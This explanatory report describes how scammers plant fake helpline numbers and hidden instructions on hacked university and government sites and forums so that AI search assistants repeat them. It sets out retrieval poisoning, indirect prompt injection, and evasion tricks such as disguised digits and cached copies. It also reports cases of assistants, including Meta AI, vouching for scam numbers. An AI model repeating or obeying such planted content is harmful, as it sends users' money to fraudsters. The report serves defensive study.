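# How Scammers Plant Web Content to Mislead AI Search Assistants

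## How assistants answer from the web, and where planted content enters

A search-grounded assistant is a chatbot or search summary that retrieves web pages and writes its answer from them. Google AI Overviews (the summaries that appear above many Google results), ChatGPT with search and Perplexity work this way. In the general design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents along with the question and answers from them instead of relying only on what it learned in training. This keeps answers up to date, but it also gives anyone who can publish a web page some chance of shaping them. Fraudsters exploit this by publishing fake support numbers, rigged reviews and hidden instructions where assistants are likely to find them. Such planted content is meant to be retrieved by an assistant and then repeated or obeyed.

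The simplest example is the fake helpline, a phone number presented as a company's support line but answered by fraudsters. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how Marcia Hannon called one. Swiss International Air Lines had changed a flight, leaving her party of six, all in their seventies and eighties, too little time to connect in Zurich. The phone number on the tickets no longer worked, and after more than an hour in the airline's chat queue, she still had 47 people ahead of her. She searched Google for a way to reach a live person, called the number it displayed, and got through at once. The man who answered offered to change the tickets and emailed her a card authorization form with the Swiss logo on it. Moments after she signed, a merchant unrelated to Swiss charged her card $4,500, and American Express flagged the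 charge as suspicious.

Couch-Friedman reports that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, have both presented such numbers as official, though her account of this call mentions only "the number Google displayed". A Reddit user whose story Android Authority picked up said specifically that an AI Overview supplied a scammer's number in response to a question about fixing a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines booking. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that chatbots have also sent people to sham call centres for banks and travel platforms.

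### From the question to the answer

When a traveller in Hannon's position asks an assistant how to reach a live person at Swiss, the assistant seldom searches for those exact words. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, then may send narrower ones after looking over the results. Google's guide for website owners describes its version, query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. For example, a question about a weedy lawn also triggers searches for herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists other techniques, such as drafting a hypothetical answer and searching for text that resembles it.

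Scammers can get content in front of an assistant without seeing the traveller's question or choosing the queries the assistant generates from it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied assistants that run many searches and write a long report. They found that on many topics the same few pages kept coming back however the assistant worded its searches. A scammer therefore only needs to be on a page that matches many related queries, and each extra query gives that page another chance to appear.

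Outsiders have more influence over retrieval than over any other step, because search engines retrieve what outsiders have published. Google's AI features use the same index and much the same systems as its ordinary results. "The whole ranking system is the old style, the old school," Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, said of AI Overviews on the company's podcast Search Off the Record (2026). In Search Engine Journal's transcript, he describes an AI Overview as a normal search with perhaps a few fan-out queries, from which the feature selects results and writes a summary. To be eligible, a page must be in Google's index and able to appear with a snippet, the short extract under a search result, and the site must not have opted out of the AI features. For ChatGPT, the site must allow OpenAI's crawler. A fraudster can meet all these conditions, so Google's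 AI features depend on ranking and spam filtering to keep fraudulent pages out.

Scammers can therefore reuse old skills from search engine optimization (SEO), which means shaping pages so that they rank higher in search results. "Black-hat" SEO does this by methods that search engines forbid. Someone who can push a fake helpline to the top of the ordinary results has already done much of the work of getting a model to retrieve it. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is newer and means shaping pages so that search-grounded assistants retrieve, cite or recommend them. Google tells site owners that many of the tricks sold as GEO have no effect on its search. But experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that authoritative wording, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in a model's answer.

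Scammers can also avoid the ranking problem by posting on pages with user-generated content (UGC), where the public can add text, such as forums, review sites and wikis. A comment under a popular Reddit thread gets whatever rank the thread already has. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis of over four billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity.

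Researchers usually assume that the attacker has modest means. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, assume someone with a small budget who can buy domains, build websites, post on social media, practise SEO and edit Wikipedia (where other editors will probably undo the change). Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can post on public platforms and use the search engine normally, which is enough to learn which pages recur, but who cannot control the search engine, the retrieval software or the model, or see the assistant's internal workings. These are sensible limits for an experiment, but real fraudsters go beyond them. Couch-Friedman describes intruders breaking into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and leaving PDF files full of fake numbers. A legitimate site that fraudsters use this way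 is called an abused host, and its reputation is one they could not buy on a small budget.

Retrieval returns more passages than the model will read, so a reranker reorders them and passes on only a few. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps twenty passages per question for analysis but gives the model only the top five. In a system like that, a planted passage ranked sixth has no effect on the answer. An outsider can't see or adjust the reranker but can choose the passage's wording, and a passage that names the airline and answers the question directly should score well no matter who wrote it. Luo and colleagues count reranking as an obstacle to planted instructions, presumably because a command to a model doesn't look much like an answer to a traveller.

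The surviving passages and the traveller's question go into the context, the text the model receives for this one answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how the software at this stage removes duplicates, tries to cover different aspects of the question, prefers recent or specialist sources, and attaches each passage's address and date. A fraudster can't control which other passages end up in the context. If the airline's own contact page is there too, the model must resolve the conflict; if not, the planted number may be the only one it has. The fraudster can more easily meet the preference for recent sources, by publishing a fresh page whenever the old one ages. Removing duplicates hinders a fraudster who posts the same text in a hundred places, but perhaps not one who rewords it each time.

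Then the model writes. Luo and colleagues put the whole process in one line:

M(Q ‖ S(Q)) = R

Here Q is the question, S(Q) is what the search returns for it, ‖ joins the two into a single text, M is the model and R is the answer. An attacker changes only the search results, from S(Q) to S′(Q), and the same model produces a different answer, R′, to the same question. The model receives the attacker's words in the same text as the traveller's, and language models have trouble telling a user's instructions from outside material.

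The last step is citation. Luo and colleagues divide a typical response into the answer, the references attached to particular paragraphs, and the sources, a list of every page the assistant visited, which usually takes a click to open. An outsider cannot control what the assistant cites, but a planted page may well be cited because the fake number really did come from it. The citation then correctly identifies the source of a false number. If the page is on an abused host, the link may even carry a university's name. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect and advises users to open the source and check that it supports the answer. A traveller who did so here would find the same fake number on the page.

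### Four causes of a wrong number

A planted page is only one explanation for a wrong number, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The number may come from a planted false statement. Retrieval poisoning means changing an assistant's answers by planting false or slanted statements in what it retrieves, without altering the model. Here the model answered from the documents, as its designers intended, but one of them contained a lie. A filter that looks for suspicious commands will find none, because the planted sentence only gives an airline's phone number, which is what the traveller wanted.

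The page may instead contain a planted instruction. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in retrieved content so that the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. The text might direct the model to present a certain number as the official one and to ignore others. In principle, a developer could prevent this by keeping instructions and data strictly apart, but this would not stop a planted false statement.

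Corrupted training data is a third possibility. Someone plants text that a developer later collects to train a model, and the model stores the error in its parameters and can repeat it without a web search. Luo and colleagues point to work by Carlini and colleagues on poisoning web-scale datasets at a practical cost, for instance by replacing the content behind web addresses that a dataset lists. This method seems poorly suited to a helpline scam, because the fraudster would have to wait for a new model, hope that it reproduced the phone number correctly, and keep the line working in the meantime. But removing the page after training would not remove the error from the model.

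Sometimes no attacker is involved, and a model produces a plausible number that has nothing to do with the company but may belong to somebody else. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes Fernando, a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from people who wanted an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop, a restaurant or a laser clinic. Where he could trace the mistake, Google's Gemini had usually given out his number, and in one case ChatGPT had. Nobody stood to gain from this, so planting is an unlikely explanation. A year earlier, Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave a private individual's number to a user who wanted a train company, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). Gizmodo (2026) reports the common assumption that models pick up real people's details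 from their training data. If so, some of these cases would involve a real person's number attached to the wrong name, rather than random digits that happen to be in use.

All four look the same to the traveller. An investigator has to find out whether a page with the number exists and whether the assistant retrieved it, and a screenshot of the answer rarely shows either.

A 2024 case in Canada shows that an assistant can help fraudsters even when they haven't planted content aimed at it. Dave Gaudreau, a former Manitoba legislator, wanted help moving his Facebook app to a new phone. He found a support number online but was suspicious of it, so he asked Meta AI, the chatbot inside Facebook Messenger. The chatbot said the number was a legitimate Facebook support line that Meta listed as a contact. Meta offers its users no telephone support, according to heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook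 users to fraudsters*. Gaudreau called and installed an app at the fraudsters' request. They spent $500 from his PayPal account on a gift card before he cut them off, and PayPal later refunded the money.

Willison (2024), in *Man caught in scam*, calls the chatbot's reply "a total hallucination". That is the most natural reading, though Meta told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that it could not verify the false information, and the published exchange does not show whether the chatbot searched the web first. The reply can be explained without a planted page, because Gaudreau included the number in his question and the chatbot's reply confirmed it. The fraudsters only had to get the number into ordinary search results, and the chatbot then removed the doubt that might have protected him.

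### Why contact details are an easy target

A phone number fits in one sentence of a forum comment, and a model can copy it into a summary without following an argument or reconciling it with anything else on the page. By contrast, a fraudster trying to mislead someone about a medical treatment would have to compete with a large body of text that contradicts the false claim.

A phone number is also hard to check by looking, because the digits don't show who owns the line. A columnist in The Bend Bulletin's *Your searches on Google for airline customer service* rang a number that Google had highlighted for JetBlue and had to ask several times before the person who answered admitted to working for a travel agency. The columnist had noticed warning signs on the results page, an odd font and a website that wasn't JetBlue's. When an assistant rewrites the page in its own prose, the odd font disappears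 and the website may appear only in a citation that the reader may not open. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, adds that chatbots present their responses as definitive answers and that people tend to trust them uncritically. Even the call can mislead, because a prompt answer feels like good service to someone who has just spent an hour in a chat queue. Genuine hotlines usually play a recorded message and put callers on hold, so European Consumer Centre Germany advises suspicion when a person picks up straight away.

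People who need such a number tend to need it urgently, which makes it hard to compare sources. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes the typical victim as a traveller who has just learned of a delay or cancellation.

Some companies publish no support number at all. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* recounts how a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian grocery-delivery service, reached a supposed support agent who asked for screen sharing and a money transfer. The service offers support only by chat, so any phone number for it is false, as was any number for Facebook support in Gaudreau's case. The correct answer to a search for such a number is that none exists, but a company has little reason to write a page about a phone line it doesn't have. Fraudsters have a strong reason to write pages listing a fake number, and a search may then find those pages because there is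 little genuine material to outrank them.

### The conditions for harm

A planted page costs the traveller money only if the assistant retrieves it, the model repeats its phone number in the answer, and the traveller calls and does what the scammer asks. Researchers have studied these steps separately. Counts of planted pages across the web cover only what assistants could retrieve. Experiments that give a model a doctored page measure how often it repeats the falsehood, but not how often a real search would have returned that page. Audits put questions to working assistants and record the answers, which tests retrieval and repetition together but doesn't show what users do next. Victims' reports describe cases in which the fraud reached a caller, without recording how many other travellers asked the same question and got the right number.

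## Reports of fake-helpline campaigns

According to The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), Alex Rivlin, who runs a property business in Las Vegas, wanted a shuttle to his cruise ship for an upcoming European holiday. He couldn't find a customer service number in Royal Caribbean's app, so he searched Google and called the number that AI Overviews highlighted.

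The man who answered knew what Royal Caribbean's shuttles in Venice cost and where they picked up passengers. When Rivlin questioned some fees and gratuities, the man explained them persuasively and offered to waive the shuttle fee. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. He became suspicious when the charge came from a company he didn't recognize, but he wasn't sure it was a scam until the next day, when two bogus charges appeared on his card. He cancelled the card and had the charges reversed.

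Most reports like this rest on one person's memory of a results page, but Rivlin's has some corroboration. The Post's columnist and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst at the search research company Near Media, found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. OpenAI told the paper that many of the pages ChatGPT had referenced seemed to have been taken down since. So at least in ChatGPT's case, the number came from the web and was not made up by the model.

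Rivlin searched for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa", according to Android Central. A Google spokesman told the Post that Google's results work well for common searches and that the company was still improving "rarer queries like these". Rare queries are easier for fraudsters to exploit because fewer genuine pages compete for them.

### What happens on the call

The impostor in Rivlin's case wanted his card details. Other fraudsters want access to the caller's phone, as in the Swiggy Instamart case, which a friend of the customer described on Reddit in 2025. The customer was trying to resolve a missing order, and the fraudster demanded money through a payment request on UPI, India's instant payment system. Accepting a UPI request sends money to whoever made it, but someone expecting a refund can easily think that accepting will bring money in.

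In an older and costlier Swiggy case, Business Today (2024) reported that the 65-year-old father of Nikhil Chawla, an influencer, lost 300,000 rupees (roughly $3,600) after his breakfast order failed to arrive. He googled the company's call centre and, according to NDTV, rang the first number that came up. The person who answered took 35,000 rupees from him. He didn't understand what had happened, so he called again to ask for a refund. A second person said a colleague had taken the first call, and the fraudsters then got remote control of the father's phone and charged most of the total to his credit card. Both outlets describe a plain Google search, so the case is not evidence about AI answers. But it shows how valuable a trusted phone number is to a fraudster, since the victim called the fake helpline again after losing money to it.

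Airline impostors often offer to cancel a ticket and rebook it. The man who spoke to Marcia Hannon, the traveller charged $4,500 in the opening example, promised to refund her old tickets after she authorised payment for new ones. The merchant on the charge was Whop, a digital marketplace. According to Couch-Friedman, American Express did not approve the charge, even though Hannon had signed for it. David Calder, a guest on a podcast about scams from AARP, the American organisation for older people, heard much the same from a fake Lufthansa agent. The agent said that his ticket had to be cancelled and that new first-class seats would cost more, but that he would get the money back. Calder received a confirmation on Lufthansa letterhead, then found flights he hadn't bought on his card statement. The promised refund makes a large charge look temporary, so the victim has less reason to object.

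The Better Business Bureau (BBB), which collects consumers' accounts of scams in North America, has a cruder example from Massachusetts. A supposed Swiss agent claimed that the caller's parents owed a surcharge of $630 on each ticket and gave a second phone number to ring for payment. The caller then recognised the fraud, but had already handed over some personal information. According to the complaint, Google's AI assistant on an iPhone supplied the first number, though nobody appears to have checked this.

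A fraudster can also profit from a call without obtaining a card number. Scripps News describes a scammer who used a traveller's reservation details to cancel her flight. Clint Henderson, a travel expert at The Points Guy, explained that the six-character booking code and the passenger's surname give access to a great deal of information. Genuine agents ask for the same two details at the start of a call, so the request gives the caller no warning.

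In the mildest version, which Globes describes, professional-sounding call centres do help with ordinary tasks but charge far more than the official rate. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) repeats a Reddit user's warning that the fake Southwest line would try to charge hundreds of dollars to correct a misspelled name. A customer who paid and got the correction might never learn that they hadn't reached the airline, and so would not report fraud. Complaints therefore probably miss many of these calls, though some of the businesses behind them may be overpriced travel agencies rather than thieves.

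It's hard to tell how many such calls begin with an assistant. Rivlin named an AI feature, as did the Swiggy Instamart customer, the Massachusetts complainant and the Reddit users who wrote about Southwest and British Airways. Hannon's account doesn't make clear whether one was involved. Callers have much the same experience either way, because the person who answers uses the same script.

### The pages behind the numbers

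Victims see the answer and seldom the page it came from. Since mid-2025 several security companies have looked for those pages.

ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) appeared on July 24, a few weeks before Rivlin's story. Prompted by a customer's question, ZeroFox, which sells threat intelligence, searched for a way to contact a travel company. One of the first results was a PDF on the University of Michigan's file-sharing drive that gave false contact details. The drive held dozens of similar PDFs from the previous 24 hours, for companies in several industries. ZeroFox found more on the sites of the University of Texas, Texas A&M, the University of Maryland and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator.

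The fraudsters then spread the material to sites unconnected to those institutions. They copied it to Goodreads, a site for book reviews and quotations, and to a customer-support knowledge base, and they posted long lists of links on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text. ZeroFox thinks the lists were meant to get the pages indexed, which is plausible because search engines discover pages largely by following links and no honest website would link to these pages.

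ZeroFox also captured a Google AI answer that presented a phone number from one of the University of Texas PDFs as genuine. It reproduced the result with other numbers, websites and brands, but doesn't say how many attempts it made or how many failed. ZeroFox says language models accepted the numbers because they appeared in so many posts across so many sites, some of them reputable. It adds that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot score sources by their domain. This may well be right, but a screenshot of an answer cannot establish it. To find out whether the university's domain made the difference, someone would have to put the same text on an unknown site and compare the answers. ZeroFox rated the alert's criticality as low.

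In December 2025 Aurascape, which sells security products for companies that use AI, announced what its researchers believed was the first real-world campaign of this kind, though ZeroFox had described a very similar one five months earlier. Aurascape added to that report by asking assistants the questions customers ask and examining both the answers and the pages behind them. When its researchers asked Perplexity for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave a scam call centre's number and labelled it the official hotline. A question about booking a British Airways flight returned the same number, described as "commonly used". Google's AI Overviews returned several fraudulent Emirates numbers with step-by-step booking instructions.

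Qi Deng, Aurascape's lead researcher, said the model was not "hallucinating a random phone number". The repeated number supports this, because a model that invented digits would be unlikely to produce the same number for two airlines, and even less likely to produce one that scammers answered. The researchers also found the planted material, which was in PDFs and web pages on government and university sites, and in WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews.

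In multiple Aurascape tests, assistants gave an airline's correct contact details while also drawing on spam pages that contained scam numbers. Deng called this contamination and predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before more of those sources reached the final answer. A more hopeful reading is that the search had returned the planted pages, but something later in the process, perhaps a genuine contact page in the context or the model's own training, still kept the false number out of the answer. Which reading is better depends on how reliably that happens, and a few tests can't show this. Someone would have to ask the same questions many times.

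In March 2026, Graphika, a company that studies coordinated online activity, shifted its focus from airlines to payment apps. It found PDFs on subdomains of 14 websites that intruders had probably compromised. The sites included local government portals and university pages, and many ran on WordPress. The PDFs repeated a few phone numbers along with phrases that people type when they need help with Apple Pay, Venmo or Cash App. Several of the subdomains displayed the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, which matched none of the sites. Graphika took this as a sign that one operation was behind them, which is a reasonable inference, although separate fraudsters using the same off-the-shelf kit could produce the same match.

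In the case Graphika analysed, an AI Overview drew on the PDFs and presented a scammer's phone number as a main contact, alongside legitimate guidance. This mixture may be more dangerous than an entirely false answer, because a reader who checks the advice and finds it sound has some reason to trust the number next to it.

Graphika had tracked one of the numbers through near-identical scams since at least November 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared. The fraudsters already had the phone line, the script and the method of planting PDFs, and AI summaries gave them another way to reach victims. Deleting pages may do little to stop the fraud, since the operators could keep the same line open for years and write new pages around it.

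The campaign seems to target a wider group than the one Graphika describes. Graphika says the campaign aims at people looking for somewhere to report a fraud, and it found AI features listing scam numbers as contacts for that purpose. But the search phrase Graphika quotes from the PDFs is about adding money to Apple Pay without a debit card, and it says the fraudsters often use phrases about bypassing security measures. Someone who has just been defrauded wouldn't search for those. Existing fraud victims are still the most vulnerable of the people the pages reach.

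The broadest count comes from a September 2026 study known as Dark Sourcery, by the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz. They built a system to detect planted posts automatically, and Globes reports that it had found active attacks on 374 well-known brands. Airlines such as Delta, Lufthansa and Qatar Airways were prominent among the targets, as were Airbnb, TripAdvisor and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts were appearing every day on government and university sites and on social media.

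These figures describe the fraudsters' posts, so a brand can be among the 374 even if no assistant has ever given a customer the number in them. The researchers did document active scams in which an AI answer gave out a false number, but Globes doesn't report how many of the brands were involved.

Dark Sourcery also reports that the fraudsters put emojis and special characters into the phone numbers, which makes the posts harder to remove. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character computers display, includes many symbols that look like ordinary digits but have different codes. A filter that searches for a known scam number as plain digits will miss the disguised version, but a language model can often still read it. The model may then write the number out normally, so the user doesn't see the characters that might have seemed odd on the original page.

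The other technique exploits cached copies of posts that a site's owner has deleted. These copies survive elsewhere, for instance on the Internet Archive, and Globes reports that assistants continue to draw on them. OpenAI had also told The Washington Post that its information can take time to update after someone removes abusive content at the source. A university administrator who deletes the PDF therefore can't remove the surviving copies or update the assistant's outdated information.

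According to Globes, most of the affected companies the researchers contacted said the problem was not theirs to deal with because nobody had breached their systems, and Google and OpenAI also rejected the reports.

Fake-helpline campaigns also target brands outside the United States, and they can work without hacked websites. *Poisoning the Algorithm*, from the personal blog of a researcher, hrtywhy, describes fraudsters in Indonesia who flooded forums and knowledge-sharing sites with fake customer service numbers. The numbers then appeared in Google's ordinary results and in Gemini's answers. A campaign like this requires only accounts on sites that accept posts from anyone.

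### The common pattern

The reports come from different investigators looking at different industries, and they describe much the same campaign.

The fraudsters word their pages like customers' questions. ZeroFox found PDFs and web addresses that spelled out questions about how to reach a brand's customer service. According to Gizmodo's summary of Aurascape's technical report, the text matches the wording of likely questions, answers them in a simple list or question-and-answer format, and repeats the brand's name next to the phone number several times. Such a page closely resembles the query, whereas a company's own contact page may have only a heading such as "Contact us" and a menu. The repetition probably helps too, because many systems split documents into short passages, and each passage then contains the number.

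Scammers place many of these pages on other people's websites, whose reputation may help the pages rank. Couch-Friedman, Aurascape and Graphika all describe intruders compromising the sites. ZeroFox advised universities and government bodies to put logins and anti-bot checks on their upload pages, which suggests that some had let anyone upload a file. Either way, the site's owner may be slow to notice. Couch-Friedman writes that the fraudsters hide the files from administrators while optimizing them for Google's crawler.

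The same number then turns up on many unrelated sites. According to the Post's columnist, Google looks for clues to what is credible, so a false number may start to look true if enough websites repeat it. Agreement between sources is good evidence when they are independent, but here a single fraudster has written all of them, and neither the assistant nor its user can easily detect that. Lasker said people find a number "corroborated by multiple sources" entirely trustworthy. The copies also make the campaign harder to remove, because a search can still find any that remain.

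Fraudsters save effort by using one phone line for several companies. Rivlin's number also served Disney and Princess, and Aurascape's served both Emirates and British Airways. Cyjax, another threat-intelligence company, found a set of pages on a free hosting service that imitated different airlines using a similar layout. An operator who answers with a vague greeting can wait for the caller to name the company. Reusing a number also makes the fraud easier to detect, since a number listed as the official line of two competing airlines almost certainly belongs to neither.

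People who call a fake helpline tend to be in trouble already, and they expect to give personal details and perhaps pay a fee. The fraudster therefore doesn't have to invent a pretext for asking, as a scammer who phones strangers does.

Investigators disagree about how new these campaigns are. Aurascape describes them as GEO, in which fraudsters try to become the single source an assistant picks, and distinguishes this from the older competition for a place in a list of links. ZeroFox calls the methods "classic SEO poisoning" and considers only their effect on AI answers new. Cyjax thinks the airline pages it found were bare, unstyled text to help search engines' crawlers. The pages' format doesn't show whether they were written for assistants, because a clear question followed by a short answer suits both language models and ordinary search engines, and fraudsters were writing such pages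 before assistants existed. Emojis in phone numbers are better evidence of adaptation to assistants, although they could also be aimed at conventional spam filters. The distinction matters to defenders because if the pages are still mostly SEO spam, better spam filtering in ordinary search would also protect assistants.

### How much weight the reports can bear

A screenshot of an assistant giving a false helpline number proves that this happened at least once. Separate investigators have documented enough such cases to leave little doubt that planted numbers reach users through several assistants, but the reports give almost no information about how often this happens.

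Published examples don't show how often assistants give out false helpline numbers, partly because investigators choose which results to report. An investigator who asks an assistant about forty companies and gets one false number will publish that one and may leave out the other thirty-nine. ZeroFox, Aurascape and Graphika didn't say how many questions they had asked to find their examples.

Assistants also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. After Aurascape's report came out, Gizmodo tried to get a fake support number and couldn't. Perplexity declined to give a number for Emirates, even when the reporter pressed. It warned that numbers in search results and PDFs were often spam and directed the reporter to the airline's website. Perplexity may have fixed the problem after Aurascape drew attention to it, the planted pages may have disappeared, or the reporter may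 have been lucky. But the reply mentioned conflicting Emirates numbers online, which suggests that the search could still find the false ones and that the assistant had become less likely to repeat them.

A few clean tests don't show that an assistant never gives out a fake helpline number. Suppose it gives the fake number one time in ten, and each try is independent. Five tries will all come back clean about 59 per cent of the time, while fifty tries will turn up the fake at least once 99.5 per cent of the time. Aurascape's screenshots and Gizmodo's failure to reproduce them could therefore both be accurate, even if the assistant hadn't changed. OpenAI closed the Dark Sourcery report partly on the ground that its findings were not reproducible, but a fault that appears in one answer out of ten is serious if thousands of people ask.

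Commercial interest is another reason to treat these reports with care. ZeroFox and Aurascape sell protection against the kinds of threats they describe, and Graphika ends its article by inviting banks to book a demonstration. That doesn't make the screenshots false, and the Post's columnist, who had nothing to sell, found the same thing. Commercial interest is more likely to affect how the companies describe their evidence. For example, Aurascape claims to have found the first campaign. It also says, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that the problem is "becoming systemic", but a handful of case studies is too few to support that.

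There are also more articles about the problem than cases, so the articles can't be counted as separate confirmations. Rivlin told his story in a Facebook video, and the Post, Android Authority and Android Central all covered it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, then stored the Post's article. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, a fraud specialist's blog, retold the story months later. It says Rivlin asked "Google's AI" for the number, whereas the Post says he searched Google and called the number an AI Overview highlighted. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers*, an entry in an automated monitor of news about AI, has an AI-generated summary that refers to victims in the plural and to repeated failures.

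Some wrong numbers in the reports are errors with no fraudster behind them. Android Authority mentions a Reddit user who found an AI Overview sending one company's customers to his client. A collection of complaints will mix such errors with planted numbers unless someone traces each number to the page it came from.

These problems would mostly lead a reader to overestimate the fraud, but others would lead to an underestimate. People who overpaid a convincing agent don't complain, and many victims who do complain will remember only that they found the number on Google. We therefore can't use the case reports to set even a rough upper or lower limit on how often assistants pass on fake helplines.

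None of the reports gives a total for the money lost. The nearest official number is in *AI is giving hackers an edge*, where Bacon (2026) cites an FBI figure of more than $893 million that Americans lost to AI-related crime in 2025. That figure covers all AI-related crime, with no separate amount for false numbers from assistants, and it may miss some of those losses. A fraudster can run a fake helpline without using AI, with only a phone and some planted pages, so a victim may not think to mention AI when reporting it, and the loss could end up in another category. Banks and card companies also absorb some of the cost. Couch-Friedman writes that they sometimes refund a customer because an investigation would be long and expensive, though they are doing so less often. A bank that skips the investigation is unlikely to find out where its customer got the phone number.

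## Measurements of planted pages across the web

Several groups of researchers have used automated crawlers to find and count planted pages. Their counts give an idea of how many such pages exist, who puts them up and how long they last.

### Search fraud before AI answers

Researchers counted fake support lines years before AI assistants searched the web. In *Dial One for Scam*, Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis (2016) studied technical support scams, in which a web page displays a fake infection warning and a number to call for help. Their crawler visited 10,000 likely misspellings of popular web addresses and 3,000 links from services that show an advert before passing the visitor on, since both often lead to malicious adverts. In 36 weeks from September 2015, it found 8,698 domain names and 1,581 phone numbers belonging to scammers.

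The researchers then rang 60 of the scammers, posing as people who knew little about computers, and let them connect to a disposable virtual machine. The scammers would open an ordinary Windows screen, such as the list of services that aren't running, and claim that hackers had stopped them. They were patient, taking 17 minutes on average to mention the price, which averaged $290.90. When 20 volunteers rang the same number at the same moment, about 11 typically got through, so most of these lines led to call centres rather than lone fraudsters. Forty-three per cent of the domains hosting the scam pages stayed up for three days or less.

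The paper also estimates that scammers took $9.7 million through just 142 of the domains. Those sites had accidentally left their visitor statistics public, so the researchers could count 1.7 million visiting IP addresses. They assumed that 2 per cent of visitors paid, a rate taken from research on fake antivirus software. The visitor count is good evidence, but nobody knows whether the 2 per cent rate applies to these scams.

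None of these pages came from a search engine. The researchers expected scammers to prefer adverts, because a page that anyone can find is also easy to report. A year later, *By Hook or by Crook* (Srinivasan, Alam and colleagues, 2017) found a great many scammers whose pages did appear in search results. The team took the most typical phrases from the text of 500 known scam sites and produced 2,600 search queries, ranging from "virus" to "hp printers technical support phone number". They ran every query daily on Google, Bing, Yahoo and two obscure search engines for eight months across 2016 and early 2017, and used a classifier to pick out the scam pages.

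The searches and the adverts beside them led to 3,996 scam hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies the site). The researchers then found another 5,225 by checking which other sites had shared servers or neighbouring addresses with these. The total of 9,221 is a fair measure of the scammers' infrastructure, but more than half of those sites never appeared in the searches. The pages advertised 3,365 different phone numbers.

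In the ordinary search results, 54 per cent of distinct links led to scams. This figure overstates how common scams were on Google overall, because the researchers took their queries from the scammers' own wording and collected up to 100 results for each. One site could also supply many links; counted by hostname, the share was 17.5 per cent. About a fifth of the scam links on Google ever reached the top 25 results, compared with 30 per cent on Bing.

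The paper's results on rare queries are more relevant to fake helplines. About half of the phrases that people typed into Google 101 to 1,000 times a month brought up 28 or more scam links, and more popular phrases brought up fewer. Google's spokesman blamed rare queries for the false phone number that Alex Rivlin got in 2025, but the weakness was already measurable in 2016.

Srinivasan and colleagues also distinguished aggressive pages, which trap visitors with pop-ups and alarms, from passive ones, which look like ordinary support sites with a few trust seals and a phone number. The typical aggressive site lasted about 9 days and the typical passive one about 100, probably because visitors have no reason to report a passive page until they have called the number. The helpline pages that investigators now find in AI answers are nearly all passive. Some impersonate the same companies as the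 2017 campaigns did, including Facebook. One of those campaigns used 36 domains to advertise Facebook customer service.

A major limitation of the study is that the researchers excluded every site with a high reputation to avoid flagging genuine repair services. They considered that a scammer might have planted a page on such a site, but thought it unlikely and left it for later work.

### Planted pages on reputable sites

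In *Seeking Nonsense, Looking for Trouble*, Liao, Yuan and colleagues (2016) found thousands of reputable sites carrying adverts planted by outsiders by searching the sites for words that didn't belong there. For example, a search for "pharmacy" restricted to Stanford University's domain brought up adverts for cheap Viagra.

A university may have good reasons to mention Viagra, so the system compared suspicious search results with the site's ordinary content to tell research articles from spam. An article about the drug shares words such as "study" and "finding" with the university's other pages, whereas spam repeats phrases like "no prescription" that rarely occur elsewhere on the site. The system took new search terms from the spam it confirmed and added them to its list, which grew from 30 terms to 597.

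The researchers ran these searches on domains with restricted membership, such as .edu and .gov, and flagged 11,473 hostnames with around a million planted links. They estimated the share of false alarms at 1.5 per cent, based on manual checks. The victims included 246 .edu domains and 175 .gov domains, about 3 per cent of each. The real share was probably higher, because the researchers divided by all the domains they believed to exist but had searched fewer than a third of them.

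Universities and governments were also slower to remove spam, so fraudsters who broke into their sites benefited from a better reputation and kept their pages up for longer. In campaigns that hit both these restricted domains and open ones such as .com, owners had removed the spam from more than 25 per cent of the open sites within ten days, compared with 12 per cent of the restricted ones.

Gambling and drugs were the most common subjects. None of the paper's ten categories covers fake helplines. The closest is travel, with adverts for cheap flights and hotels on 972 hostnames. Liao and colleagues measured how many reputable sites were open to this kind of abuse ten years ago, before AI search assistants existed.

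Newer counts exist for PDFs, the format in which Graphika and others found fake helpline numbers. Stivala, Graziano and colleagues (2023), in *From Attachments to SEO*, examined 176,208 malicious PDFs that security companies had collected between December 2020 and June 2021. These "clickbait PDFs" contain no malware. The first page shows bait, such as a fake "I'm not a robot" box, that opens a harmful website when clicked. The three largest families, which made up 89 per cent of the collection, reached their victims through search engines rather than the email attachments people tend to associate with malicious PDFs.

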